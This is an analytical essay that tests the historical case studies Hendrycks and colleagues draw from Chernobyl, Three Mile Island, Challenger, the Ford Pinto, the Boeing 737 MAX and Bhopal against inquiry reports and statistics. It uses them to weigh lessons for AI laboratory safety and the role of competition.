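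Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, thought the advisers were still too hard on the operators. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, Dyatlov (1995) disputed, among other things, the theory that a high flow of coolant had made the reactor unstable by causing water to boil at the bottom of the core. He said he had pointed out this error to the IAEA's director general in 1987. Dyatlov had a personal interest in blaming the design, because he had supervised the test and gone to prison over the accident. But his disagreement with the advisers was partly about physics, which other engineers could check. The advisers admitted that they didn't know for certain what had started the surge, but argued that this hardly mattered because several of the reactor's weaknesses could have caused it.

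Some pages after their account of the Chernobyl night shift, Hendrycks and colleagues use the accident to recommend a "questioning attitude", in which staff keep looking for things that might be wrong. They write that the safety measures failed to deal with the reactor's design flaws and poor operating procedures, and that questioning the reactor's safety during the test might have prevented the explosion.

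A questioning attitude might have helped at Chernobyl if someone had asked the question early enough. The Shteynberg commission thought that from about 00:30 the operators probably could not have used the emergency shutdown without damaging the core, though it wanted more studies to confirm this. An engineer who pressed the button at 00:45 as a precaution might therefore have damaged the reactor too. The commission also described how an RBMK could get into a similar state after an automatic cut in power, without anyone breaking a rule. Questioning would have been most useful in the design office in 1983, where people already had the evidence.

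### Whether there was external pressure

Hendrycks and colleagues write that there were no external pressures, by which they seem to mean mainly that Chernobyl was "a state-run project without the pressures of international competition". This is true, and it is enough to support their argument that ending competition between AI companies would not end accidents. But a reader could easily and wrongly conclude that nobody was pushing the plant to produce.

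The clearest example is the request from the grid controller in Kiev, outside the plant, for electricity. The plant postponed a safety test by nine hours to supply it, which left the test to a night crew. The delay also meant that the reactor ran for about 11 hours without its emergency cooling. The IAEA's advisers considered this a sign of poor safety culture, even though it made no difference to the explosion.

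It is less clear whether the delay harmed the reactor. The advisers attribute the difficulty in raising power partly to the long period at half power. But the recorded margin rose from 13.2 rods at 07:10 to 26 at 23:10, just before the operators resumed reducing power. The reactor was apparently in a better state after the delay than it had been that morning, and the collapse in power at 00:28 did more damage.

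The Shteynberg commission wrote that electricity production had always taken priority in Soviet nuclear power, and that bonuses and penalties encouraged staff to choose output over safety. It thought this had influenced the operators on the night of the accident. Economics also influenced the reactor's design. The designers accepted a large positive void coefficient to get more energy from each load of fuel. When a reactor was being chosen for the site in the late 1960s, planners rated the RBMK the worst of three options on engineering and economic grounds. The ministries first approved a gas-cooled design, then changed their minds because equipment for the RBMK was easier to get.

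The regulator was too weak to resist any of this. Until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. So Chernobyl shows that a state monopoly can have a terrible accident, but it is poor evidence about what happens in an organisation under no pressure. An AI project that a government ran to escape commercial competition could still have targets, deadlines and officials who wanted results.

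### The tag and the valve at Three Mile Island

The American accident involved a different kind of reactor and failure. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, stopped working. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape.

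The operators thought the valve was shut because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. A gauge also suggested that the cooling system had too much water in it, when it was filling with steam. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the system, so they cut back the emergency water that pumps were automatically adding. More than two hours passed before someone closed a second valve behind the stuck one. By then the core was badly damaged, and later inspections found that about half of it had melted.

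Hendrycks and colleagues tell a different part of this story. They write that a yellow maintenance tag covered lights on the panel, so the operators didn't notice closed valves in the emergency feedwater lines, which carried backup water to the steam generators. Somebody had left two valves closed after a maintenance check. The tag hid only one of the two lights, and no one has explained why the operators missed the other.

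An operator found the closed valves after eight minutes and opened them. The missing feedwater made the first minutes more confusing but did little damage to the core. The relief valve leaked for more than two hours and drained water from the reactor. Without this leak, the closed feedwater valves would probably have been a minor incident. The operators would probably still have faced a leak they could not recognise even if the feedwater valves had been open all along.

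The tag is a memorable example because it is such a small detail in a nuclear accident. Hendrycks and colleagues accurately call it "a contributing factor" to the operators' poor grasp of the situation. But the misleading light is a better example for AI. The panel showed the operators what the system had ordered, when they needed to know what had happened. Someone who relies on an AI agent's message that it has finished a task could make the same mistake.

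US safety rules also meant that the relief valve received less scrutiny. Licence applicants had to analyse accidents that began with a single failure, but not independent failures of two systems. The valve did not count as "safety-related" because there was another valve behind it. The same sort of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged colleagues to send out clearer instructions, but no warning reached Three Mile Island in time.

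The overview's statement that America "came close to experiencing its own Chernobyl" is an overstatement. In an American reactor of this type, losing water stops the chain reaction, so a power surge like the one at Chernobyl could not have happened. The danger came from heat that the fuel continued to produce after shutdown. Unit 2 also had a strong containment building around the whole reactor, which held. Both accidents did involve a stuck or misdesigned safety device, instruments that hid the problem, and an earlier warning that never reached the operators.

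The response to Three Mile Island was also different, and the Shteynberg commission noted with approval that American designers had not tried to put all the blame on staff. It quoted Edward Frederick, one of the operators, who had written that engineers must analyse every situation before an operator has to face it. This is a good rule for a reactor, but it may be impossible to follow for a general-purpose AI system, because people can use such a system in more situations than any engineer could list.

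### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Starting from the accident at Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. His theory depends on two properties of those systems.

One is complex interaction, which means that in some systems a fault in one part can affect another in a way that nobody planned and that operators cannot see at the time. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and 161,700 groups of three, so nobody can test every combination of failures. At Three Mile Island, a failed pump, a stuck valve, closed backup valves and a misleading light were each fairly ordinary, but together they produced a situation that the operators could not understand.

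Perrow's other property is tight coupling, which means that one event quickly leads to the next and there is little slack. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because the rest of it carries on if a lecturer is ill. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled, so operators don't have the time they need to work out what is going wrong.

By "normal" Perrow meant that such accidents follow from how the system is built. He did not mean that they are frequent. This makes "inevitable" a weaker word than it sounds. Suppose that a type of reactor has one chance in 1,000 of a serious accident each year. The probability of at least one accident in 1,000 years of operation, summed over all the reactors, is

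1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 63%

If better management cut the yearly chance to one in 10,000, the cumulative chance would be about 10%. At either rate, an accident is bound to happen if people run enough reactors for long enough. But most people would think the lower risk well worth having.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on Perrow when they call accidents inevitable. Three Mile Island fits his theory well. Chernobyl fits it less well, because engineers had observed the crucial interaction between the rods and the water three years earlier. Perrow's theory explains why people fail to anticipate an accident, but at Chernobyl the larger failure was that people who knew about the danger did not fix it or explain it to the operators.

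### Organisations that avoid accidents

In the 1980s a group of researchers, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, asked instead how high reliability organisations manage to have so few accidents. They spent time on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at a nuclear plant.

They found some common habits. On an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing if something looks wrong. Decisions usually come down through the ranks, but in an emergency people listen to whoever knows most about the problem. Crews train constantly, check one another's work and report small mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues describe similar habits, such as a "preoccupation with failure" and careful study of near misses.

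The two theories disagree about whether these habits are enough. One dispute is over backups, which the Berkeley researchers regarded as a major source of reliability. Perrow thought that each backup also adds parts, and so more ways for parts to interact, and may encourage people to relax. The relief valve at Three Mile Island supports his view, since having a backup made regulators worry less about it.

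They also disagree about who should make decisions. Perrow thought that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to investigate, while tightly coupled systems need strict obedience to procedures because there is no time to think. He thought no organisation could fully do both. The Berkeley researchers replied that aircraft carriers switch between the two. At Chernobyl neither approach would have been safe by itself, because the operators made things worse by improvising and the procedures were also wrong.

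The Berkeley research also has a selection problem, because it covered only organisations with excellent records. Other organisations with the same habits may have had poor records.

Another problem with reliability as a goal is that a reliable part can still be unsafe. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argued that the Berkeley group's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems, and Chernobyl illustrates one reason to take this seriously. A part is reliable if it does what its designers built it to do. The control rods did that when they pushed water out of the core, so more reliable rods of the same design would not have been any safer.

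### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to decide between the theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case in which the optimists should have been right, the US military's control of nuclear weapons. The military's leaders had every reason to put safety first, and they had plenty of money, strict discipline and many backups. Their record also appeared excellent, because no American nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident. If normal accident theory explained events even here, that would be strong evidence for it.

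Sagan found what his publisher, Princeton University Press, calls a "hidden history of frightening 'close calls'" in formerly classified archives. One of his main examples was the 1968 crash of a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs near the American radar base at Thule, Greenland. The crew were watching the base as a safety measure, so that commanders would know whether a loss of contact meant a Soviet attack or only a broken line. But the flight also created a new way for a false alarm to arise, because if the plane had hit the base and a bomb had gone off, the accident could have looked like a Soviet attack.

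Sagan also found that military organisations often hid or explained away their mistakes, so they learned less from them than the optimists expected. He concluded that normal accident theory gave the better account.

The test is less conclusive than it looks, because none of Sagan's close calls led to an accidental nuclear explosion or to war. Optimists and pessimists can still disagree about whether the safeguards worked or the country was lucky. The same disagreement could follow almost any near miss, because the theories make few predictions about how many near misses there should be for each disaster. Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, also objected that his group had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident, and had only tried to explain some unusually good safety records.

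Sagan refuted a strong version of the optimistic theory, in which a good record shows that a system is safe, but he did not show that effort makes no difference. Perrow's theory is best read as explaining why the risk cannot reach zero, and the Berkeley research as a source of ideas for reducing it. Read this way, the two are compatible, though their recommendations about backups still conflict.

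Hendrycks and colleagues write that organisations working with complex systems should concentrate on keeping accidents from growing into catastrophes, since they cannot eliminate accidents. This is reasonable advice for many systems, but it fits awkwardly with Perrow's argument. He worried most about tightly coupled systems because people cannot stop accidents in them from spreading. Developers have to make such a system less tightly coupled before they can keep its accidents small. Hendrycks and colleagues do recommend loose coupling in a list of design principles, but they don't explain that their answer to Perrow depends on it.

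### What carries over to AI laboratories

The lesson about hidden faults applies to AI better than any other lesson of the two accidents. The RBMK had run for years, and designers used its record to assure people that it was safe. Its fault appeared only when several unusual conditions coincided. AI developers test systems under some conditions and release them into many others, so a long period without trouble could be weak evidence that the systems are safe in conditions the developers haven't tried.

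Secrecy about earlier incidents could matter just as much. If Chernobyl's operators had known what engineers saw at Ignalina, or if Three Mile Island's operators had known about the earlier incident at Davis-Besse, they might well have acted differently. A company that finds a dangerous behaviour in its own model has similar reasons to keep quiet, including embarrassment, legal risk and the hope that the conditions will never arise again. Rival companies that train similar models in similar ways may have the same fault, and an incident report describing the conditions in which it appeared would help them more than a general promise to take safety seriously.

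Chernobyl also shows the danger of changing a safety test partway through. The crew were in an unfamiliar situation late at night, after a long delay, and they changed the plan so that they could finish. The IAEA's advisers recommended that when a test cannot go as planned, staff should stop until someone has properly assessed the changes. An AI laboratory could adopt this rule unchanged. It would matter most for what Hendrycks and colleagues call gain-of-function research, in which developers deliberately make a system dangerous to study it.

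A less obvious similarity is the habit of giving people jobs that the design should do. The Shteynberg commission complained that the RBMK's designers relied on the operators to keep enough rods in the core instead of building a system to shut the reactor down automatically. At low power, an operator might sometimes have to make as many as 1,000 adjustments an hour. An AI company does something similar if it asks one employee to approve every action of a fast-moving system and then counts that employee as a safeguard.

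AI developers have no theory comparable to reactor physics. Once Soviet engineers admitted that the reactor was at fault, they could calculate what to change. They added up to 90 absorbers to the core to reduce the void coefficient, redesigned the rods, cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12 and installed a faster emergency system. AI developers might ignore a fault they are able to understand, as Chernobyl's designers did, but their systems might also have a fault that nobody yet knows how to look for.

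The accidents also differ from AI in their reach. Fallout from Chernobyl spread across much of Europe, but it came from one reactor, whose explosion did not cause other RBMKs to explode. A stolen AI model would not be confined to one site. But a model that stays on its developer's computers is easier to correct than the RBMKs, which the Soviet Union needed years to modify. Comparing AI to a single site therefore understates the danger from a model that has escaped its developer's control, and may overstate the danger from one that hasn't.

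Perrow's two properties are more useful here than complexity alone. He classed research and development firms as complex but loosely coupled. A team that finds something strange during an experiment can often stop for a week to think. A released system that acts on its own through thousands of other programs is much more tightly coupled, because its errors can spread before anyone looks at them. The same company could run both, and would need stricter rules for the released system.

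### Running a laboratory as a high reliability organisation

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that AI laboratories borrow the practices of high reliability organisations. Staff would report every mistake and anomaly, and laboratories would have plans for responding to incidents. They recommend outside "red teams", who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and gradual releases that let developers fix problems before most people have access. Each company would appoint a chief risk officer and an internal audit team that reports to the board. Before training a system, developers would have to give positive evidence that it was safe, rather than leave critics to prove it dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues add that these practices are "not a panacea" and that AI will need further measures.

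Some of this would have helped at Chernobyl. Rules at the time did not require the plant to get the reactor's designers or the regulator to approve the test, and an outside reviewer who understood the reactor might have objected. Requiring positive evidence would have helped even more. The designers' official safety report listed no violations of the safety rules, although the design broke several, and the authorities approved it.

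An internal risk officer is a weaker safeguard. Chernobyl's chief engineer had the authority to stop the emergency cooling from being disconnected, but he approved it. He worked for a plant whose purpose was to produce electricity. The term "safety culture" comes from INSAG-1, and the IAEA's advisers later applied it to designers, ministries and regulators as well as plant staff, tracing it back to a country's laws. Hendrycks and colleagues do recommend regulation, but their discussion of safety culture is mainly about the members of an organisation. The term's history suggests that a laboratory would struggle to maintain a good safety culture if everyone above and around it wanted speed.

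The example of aircraft carriers may also apply only partly to AI laboratories. Carrier crews land planes every day with equipment that changes slowly, and they can practise the same emergency hundreds of times. A laboratory that trains a new and more capable system every few months has less chance to learn by repetition. The closest match is probably in routine work, such as protecting model files from theft, controlling who can change a training run and responding to alarms. The habit of reporting anomalies may help a laboratory predict what a new model will do, but experience with the previous model could mislead it.

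Strict rules can also fail when staff don't know the reasons for them. Chernobyl's operators broke the 15-rod limit partly because everyone had told them it was for keeping power even, and they thought they could manage that by hand. If they had known the limit kept the shutdown button from becoming a hazard, they would have had a much stronger reason to respect it. An AI laboratory that copied a nuclear plant's rulebook without explaining the reasons could expect its engineers to work around the rules.

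Perrow went further, recommending that society abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons because better management would not make them safe enough. He judged technologies by how much harm their accidents could do and how much it would cost to replace them. Someone who accepts his theory, and also believes that an AI accident could kill a large part of humanity, has a strong argument for not building such systems at all. Hendrycks and colleagues accept both premises but mostly recommend building them more carefully and more slowly. That advice makes sense only if the Berkeley researchers are closer to the truth than Perrow, and good organisations can make catastrophic accidents very unlikely.

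## Challenger, the Ford Pinto and the effect of competition

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. Hendrycks and colleagues count it among the disasters that happened without competitive pressure, and they partly blame competition for the Ford Pinto, the Boeing 737 MAX and Bhopal. Some of these cases fit poorly in their group.

### The booster joint

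Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the ground. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made them in steel sections that workers connected at the launch site, at three "field joints" per booster. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, to keep hot gas from escaping. When the booster fired, the pressure was supposed to push the rings into the gap and seal it. A 1977 test showed that the pressure also bent the joint open, widening the gap just when the rings had to fill it.

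Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected to the design within weeks. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving it unchanged was "unacceptable". According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one ring by 0.053 inches. A year later, Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup once the joint had bent. They reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle, and the flights continued.

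In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest yet, and soot got past the first ring in two of the field joints. In July, after another flight had worse damage to a different joint, Marshall imposed a "launch constraint", which should have stopped launches until someone dealt with the problem. Lawrence Mulloy, the manager of the booster project, waived it six times in a row. By October Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, was so frustrated by the slow work on a new seal that he began a report with "HELP!"

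### The teleconference of 27 January

The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). Cold rubber is stiff, and Thiokol's engineers feared that the first O-ring would move into place too slowly. By the time that ring failed, the joint might have opened too far for the second ring to help. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing the joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

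At 8:45 on the evening before the launch, Thiokol's staff in Utah held a teleconference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled", but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected to a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and said it might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. Someone pointed out that gas had got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly could not put a number on his concern when asked.

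Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately but took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch again, with sketches and photographs, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching.

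Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol usually had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night the company was trying to prove they were not, and it couldn't. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference. The senior officials responsible for the final decision, including the launch director, never heard about the engineers' objections. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its mind at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer".

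Challenger took off the next morning with its O-rings at about 31°F (−1°C), and hot gas escaped through a joint in the right booster.

### Whether the managers were gambling

A common view is that the managers knew the launch was dangerous and took the risk to keep to the schedule. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, called the earlier decisions "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe flight led NASA to lower its standards a little. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking rules for the sake of production, but in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she concluded that most of them had followed NASA's rules and believed the shuttle was safe enough to fly.

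Vaughan called the process normalization of deviance. Engineers find damage that the design does not allow for, study it and decide that it is tolerable. The shuttle flies safely, and they come to expect that damage. When slightly worse damage appears, they compare it with this new standard rather than the original design.

The O-ring records fit this description well. The design allowed for no erosion of the rings. By March 1984 engineers had calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. NASA therefore accepted erosion, with a margin of about 5 percent. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, although the latest calculation had put the maximum at 0.070. Thiokol and Marshall blamed the leak-check procedure, changed it and kept flying. Because erosion had become normal, the booster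 project did not log it as an anomaly, and the system that should have alerted senior managers failed to track it.

Vaughan also used the term "structural secrecy", which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) explains as a lack of communication within the layers of NASA's administration. This differs from a cover-up. At each review, managers summarised a technical problem for the level above and gave less space to the doubts about it. In February 1985, for example, an 18-page analysis of the cold flight became a one-page chart that listed the damage as an "acceptable risk" and did not mention temperature.

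The testimony supports Vaughan's account of the years before the accident. Even Boisjoly had a reason for thinking flights at ordinary temperatures were acceptable, and he presented it that evening along with his objections to flying in the cold. The Rogers Commission thought neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers had believed the erosion was critical. Nobody had told the officials at the top about the risk, so they cannot have gambled on it.

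Vaughan's explanation is less convincing for the teleconference. By then a group of engineers had plainly recommended against launching, and their managers overruled them after the customer complained. Vaughan answered that NASA's engineering culture expected numbers, while Boisjoly's argument rested on soot he had seen. That explains why he failed to persuade people, but it doesn't fully explain why uncertainty counted in favour of launching.

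The two explanations suggest different remedies. If managers gamble knowingly, penalties and whistleblower protection should help. These would help much less with normalization, because nobody involved thinks there is anything to report. An AI company worried about normalization could write down before a test which results would stop a release, and ask people who had not worked on the system to judge the results. NASA's launch constraint was a rule of this kind, but NASA let the project manager waive it.

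### The flights without damage

NASA's best argument that evening was that O-rings had suffered damage at both 53°F and 75°F. According to the Rogers Commission, the managers looked only at flights with damage, and among those there was no obvious pattern. There were seven, spread fairly evenly between the two temperatures. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included:

| O-ring temperature | Flights with damage to field joints | Flights without known damage |
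|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

Later accounts often blame the engineers for this omission. The design theorist Edward Tufte argued that they had the evidence they needed and displayed it badly. *Representation and Misrepresentation*, an article that Boisjoly co-wrote, defends them and accuses Tufte of presuming fault without being sure of the facts. The famous graph that shows only the damaged flights appears in the commission's report, which attributes the comparison to managers. The engineers did not present a graph of all the flights either, and one would have helped them, though they made the right recommendation without it.

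A simple calculation shows how strong the pattern was. One of the warm flights lost its boosters at sea, so inspectors had results for 23 flights, seven of them with damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven is

7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 ≈ 0.4%

One of those four flights had taken place earlier that month, and its damage came to light too late for Challenger's formal readiness review. Without that flight, the figure is about 1.3%, which should still have worried anyone who calculated it. These figures somewhat overstate the case, because people chose the dividing line of about 65°F after seeing the data.

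In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis of the same 23 flights. They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how a probability changes with some other quantity. Their estimate of the chance of damage to the first O-ring in any one field joint, at a temperature of T degrees Fahrenheit, was

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(5.085 − 0.1156T))

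The shuttle's two boosters had six field joints between them, so the formula also gives an expected number of damaged joints per flight.

| Temperature | Chance of damage in one joint | Expected damaged joints out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 3% | 0.2 |
| 60°F | 14% | 0.8 |
| 53°F | 26% | 1.6 |
| 31°F | 82% | 4.9 |

A damaged ring would not necessarily cause a disaster, because it could still seal, and if it did not, the second ring might hold. Dalal and colleagues combined estimates for each of these steps and put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13 percent or more at 31°F, compared with about 2 percent at 60°F. The figures for 31°F are uncertain because that is 22 degrees below the lowest temperature in the data, but NASA did not need a precise figure to see that waiting for a warmer day was safer.

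The 13 percent estimate also helps explain normalization. If it was about right, Challenger was likely to survive the launch, and NASA would have had a successful flight at 31°F to cite the next time an engineer objected to the cold.

A list of disasters, like the list of damaged flights, suffers from selection on the outcome. Leaving out the safe flights hid the effect of temperature, and leaving out companies that competed safely could hide or exaggerate an effect of competition.

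### Whether NASA faced competition

Hendrycks and colleagues open their chapter *Organizational Risks* with Challenger, and argue that the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union had largely ended by 1986. They write that the launch went ahead "despite the absence of competitive pressure", a claim that Hendrycks's later textbook repeats. In the same paragraph they say that keeping up the pace of launches had taken priority over safety, but they don't explain why the pace mattered so much to NASA without rivals.

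NASA had rivals. The European rocket Ariane first flew in 1979, and by 1982 it was competing with the shuttle to launch commercial satellites, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), from the inquiry into the loss of a second shuttle. NASA charged customers $42 million for a launch that cost it more than three times as much. By the end of 1985 the shuttle had launched 24 communications satellites, and NASA had orders for 44 more commercial launches.

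In August 1985, five months before the Challenger accident, The Christian Science Monitor's *Cloudy future overshadows shuttle success* reported that Ariane was due to launch nine of that year's 21 communications satellites and the shuttle the other twelve. The Soviet Union was offering some launches at about half the price of either. NASA's administrator and other officials readily admitted that delays and foreign competition had badly hurt the shuttle's commercial prospects.

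The Rogers Commission found that commitments to customers had turned into pressure to launch a certain number of flights a year and to launch them on time. NASA flew nine missions in 1985, planned 15 for 1986 and wanted 24 a year by 1990. Some contract staff worked 72 hours a week or more. Spare parts were so scarce that workers preparing Challenger took 45 of about 300 required parts from other shuttles. These strains left people less time to study one flight before the next, though they did not damage an O-ring. NASA held Challenger's main readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit.

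Competition was not the only source of the pressure, and perhaps not the main one. NASA won approval for the shuttle by arguing that a reusable vehicle would be cheap if it flew often, and its early economic case assumed 50 flights a year. It made that argument before European governments decided to build Ariane in 1973. The United States had also made the shuttle its main launcher for civilian and military satellites. In a recommendation reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the commission said that relying on a single launcher had created "relentless pressure" to fly more often. Some of the pressure therefore came from the lack of an alternative to the shuttle rather than from competition.

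There is also no evidence that anyone outside NASA and its contractors pushed for the launch that morning. The Rogers Commission questioned everyone who had played a key role, and all of them denied under oath that there had been outside pressure. Rumours that the White House wanted the crew to speak live during the president's State of the Union address were baseless. Challenger's main cargo was a NASA communications satellite, so no commercial customer was waiting for this flight.

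Thiokol had commercial motives of its own. It won the booster contract in 1973 over three other companies. NASA's evaluators ranked its proposal last on design and development, but its bid was the lowest. In 1986, to please NASA, its managers reversed their recommendation not to launch Challenger.

Challenger is a bad example of a disaster without competitive pressure, although Hendrycks and colleagues are right that the superpower space race did not cause it. The accident fits better with the cases in which a rival added pressure to a schedule that was already too ambitious, and nobody can say how much.

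### The Ford Pinto

Hendrycks and colleagues say that Ford, under pressure from imported cars, planned to develop the Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear-end collision. They add that numerous people died and that a jury held Ford liable. The law professor Gary Schwartz found in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991) that much of the popular version of this story was wrong.

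The best-known evidence against Ford is a memo comparing the cost of a safety improvement with the value of the lives it would save. Ford prepared the memo for the federal safety regulator, although many people believe the company used it to decide against fixing the Pinto. The memo dealt with fuel leaks in rollovers and covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks from all American manufacturers. The improvement would cost $11 a vehicle, or about $137 million in all. Ford put the benefit at $49.5 million, assuming the change would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. It valued each life at $200,000, a figure that came from the regulator. Hendrycks and colleagues do not mention the memo, but many of their readers will have heard of it.

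Schwartz also looked at how dangerous the car was. The regulator had counted 27 deaths in Pinto fires after rear-end collisions, while critics had claimed that Pinto fires killed 500 people or more. In 1975 and 1976, Pintos made up 1.9 percent of cars on American roads and were involved in 1.9 percent of fatal accidents with a fire. The Pinto's overall death rate was similar to that of other small cars and lower than the Volkswagen Beetle's. Its record was somewhat worse than that of other small cars for fatal fires after rear-end collisions, the type of accident that made it famous.

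Schwartz cleared Ford only in part. The company's own crash tests had shown that the tank was vulnerable, and it chose not to make changes that would have cost a few dollars a car. The jury in the most famous case, in 1978, had good reason to hold Ford responsible. Its verdict concerned a single crash that killed one person and badly burned another, not the series of deaths that the overview's wording suggests.

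Competition probably affected the Pinto's design, since Ford wanted a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000, to compete with the Beetle and other small cars. But American manufacturers then commonly put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, even on larger cars that competed little with imports. The Pinto shows that a company may leave a known hazard in a product to save money. It is weaker evidence that competition was the reason, and it does not show that Ford's hurry made the car unusually deadly.

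### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a much better example. In December 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. The next summer American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for years, was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but within weeks it decided to put new engines on the 737, which would take less time.

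The new engines were larger and sat further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a faulty sensor reading made the software push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people.

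After an 18-month investigation, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that competition with Airbus had put Boeing's staff under great pressure to cut costs and keep to schedule. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required it. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. In this case investigators could trace the deaths to a design choice and that choice to competition with Airbus.

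Competition was only part of the cause. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had set the Lion Air sensor incorrectly and that the aircraft had flown with the same fault the day before. The American regulator had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees and did not understand how powerful MCAS had become.

The Boeing 737 MAX example lacks a comparison with Airbus. Airbus was competing for the same customers and was also fitting new engines to an old design, but its aircraft did not have a similar pair of crashes. Someone who knew only that the two companies were competing fiercely could not have predicted which would have the disaster. Knowing how each company tested software that could override a pilot would have been more useful.

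### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous liquid used to make pesticide, at a plant in the Indian city of Bhopal. The reaction produced heat and pressure, and a cloud of gas spread over the city as people slept. Union Carbide, the American company that owned just over half of the plant's operator, has always maintained that a worker put the water in deliberately. Others think it leaked in while staff were washing out pipes. Either way, the plant had shut down the refrigeration that kept the tank cool, and the flare tower, meant to burn escaping gas, was out of service. Both might have limited the disaster if they had been working.

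Hendrycks and colleagues correctly say that the company had cut spending on maintenance and training as profits fell, and add that people often attribute the cuts to competitive pressure. But profits can also fall for other reasons. Indian farmers were buying much less of the pesticide than the company had expected when it built the plant. Some had switched to cheaper products, which is competition, but others had suffered droughts and had little money for any pesticide. By 1984 the plant was running far below capacity, and the company was trying to sell it.

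A monopoly with a failing factory would also have had reasons to cut maintenance. Bhopal is better evidence about what happens to safety when a business is losing money and its owners no longer expect it to recover. In a race, by contrast, companies spend heavily because they expect to make a fortune. Bhopal would be a good comparison for an AI company that neglected safety because it was running out of money, but a weaker one for a rich company in a hurry.

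### Measuring the effect of competition

The following table uses the overview's own classification, and so it counts Challenger as a case without competition.

| | Competition present | Competition absent or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | Ford Pinto, Boeing 737 MAX, Bhopal | Challenger, Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Sverdlovsk |
| No disaster | None | Aircraft carriers, air traffic control |

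The cases in the top right are meant to show that disasters can happen without competition. One good example is enough to show this, but most of these are doubtful. The Space Shuttle competed with Ariane for satellite launches. Chernobyl had no rivals, but it did have production targets. The Sverdlovsk laboratory was making anthrax for a possible war with the United States, so it had a military rival. Three Mile Island is the clearest case, because its owner was a regulated utility that did not have to compete for customers. It was also by far the least deadly, with no confirmed deaths from radiation. The claim still holds, but the evidence for it is weaker than the overview's list suggests.

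Measuring how much competition matters requires all four boxes, with numbers in them:

relative risk = (disasters with competition ÷ all cases with competition) ÷ (disasters without competition ÷ all cases without competition)

A result of 1 would mean that competition made no difference, and a result of 3 would mean that competition was associated with three times the risk. The overview's cases aren't enough to calculate a result, because they include neither total.

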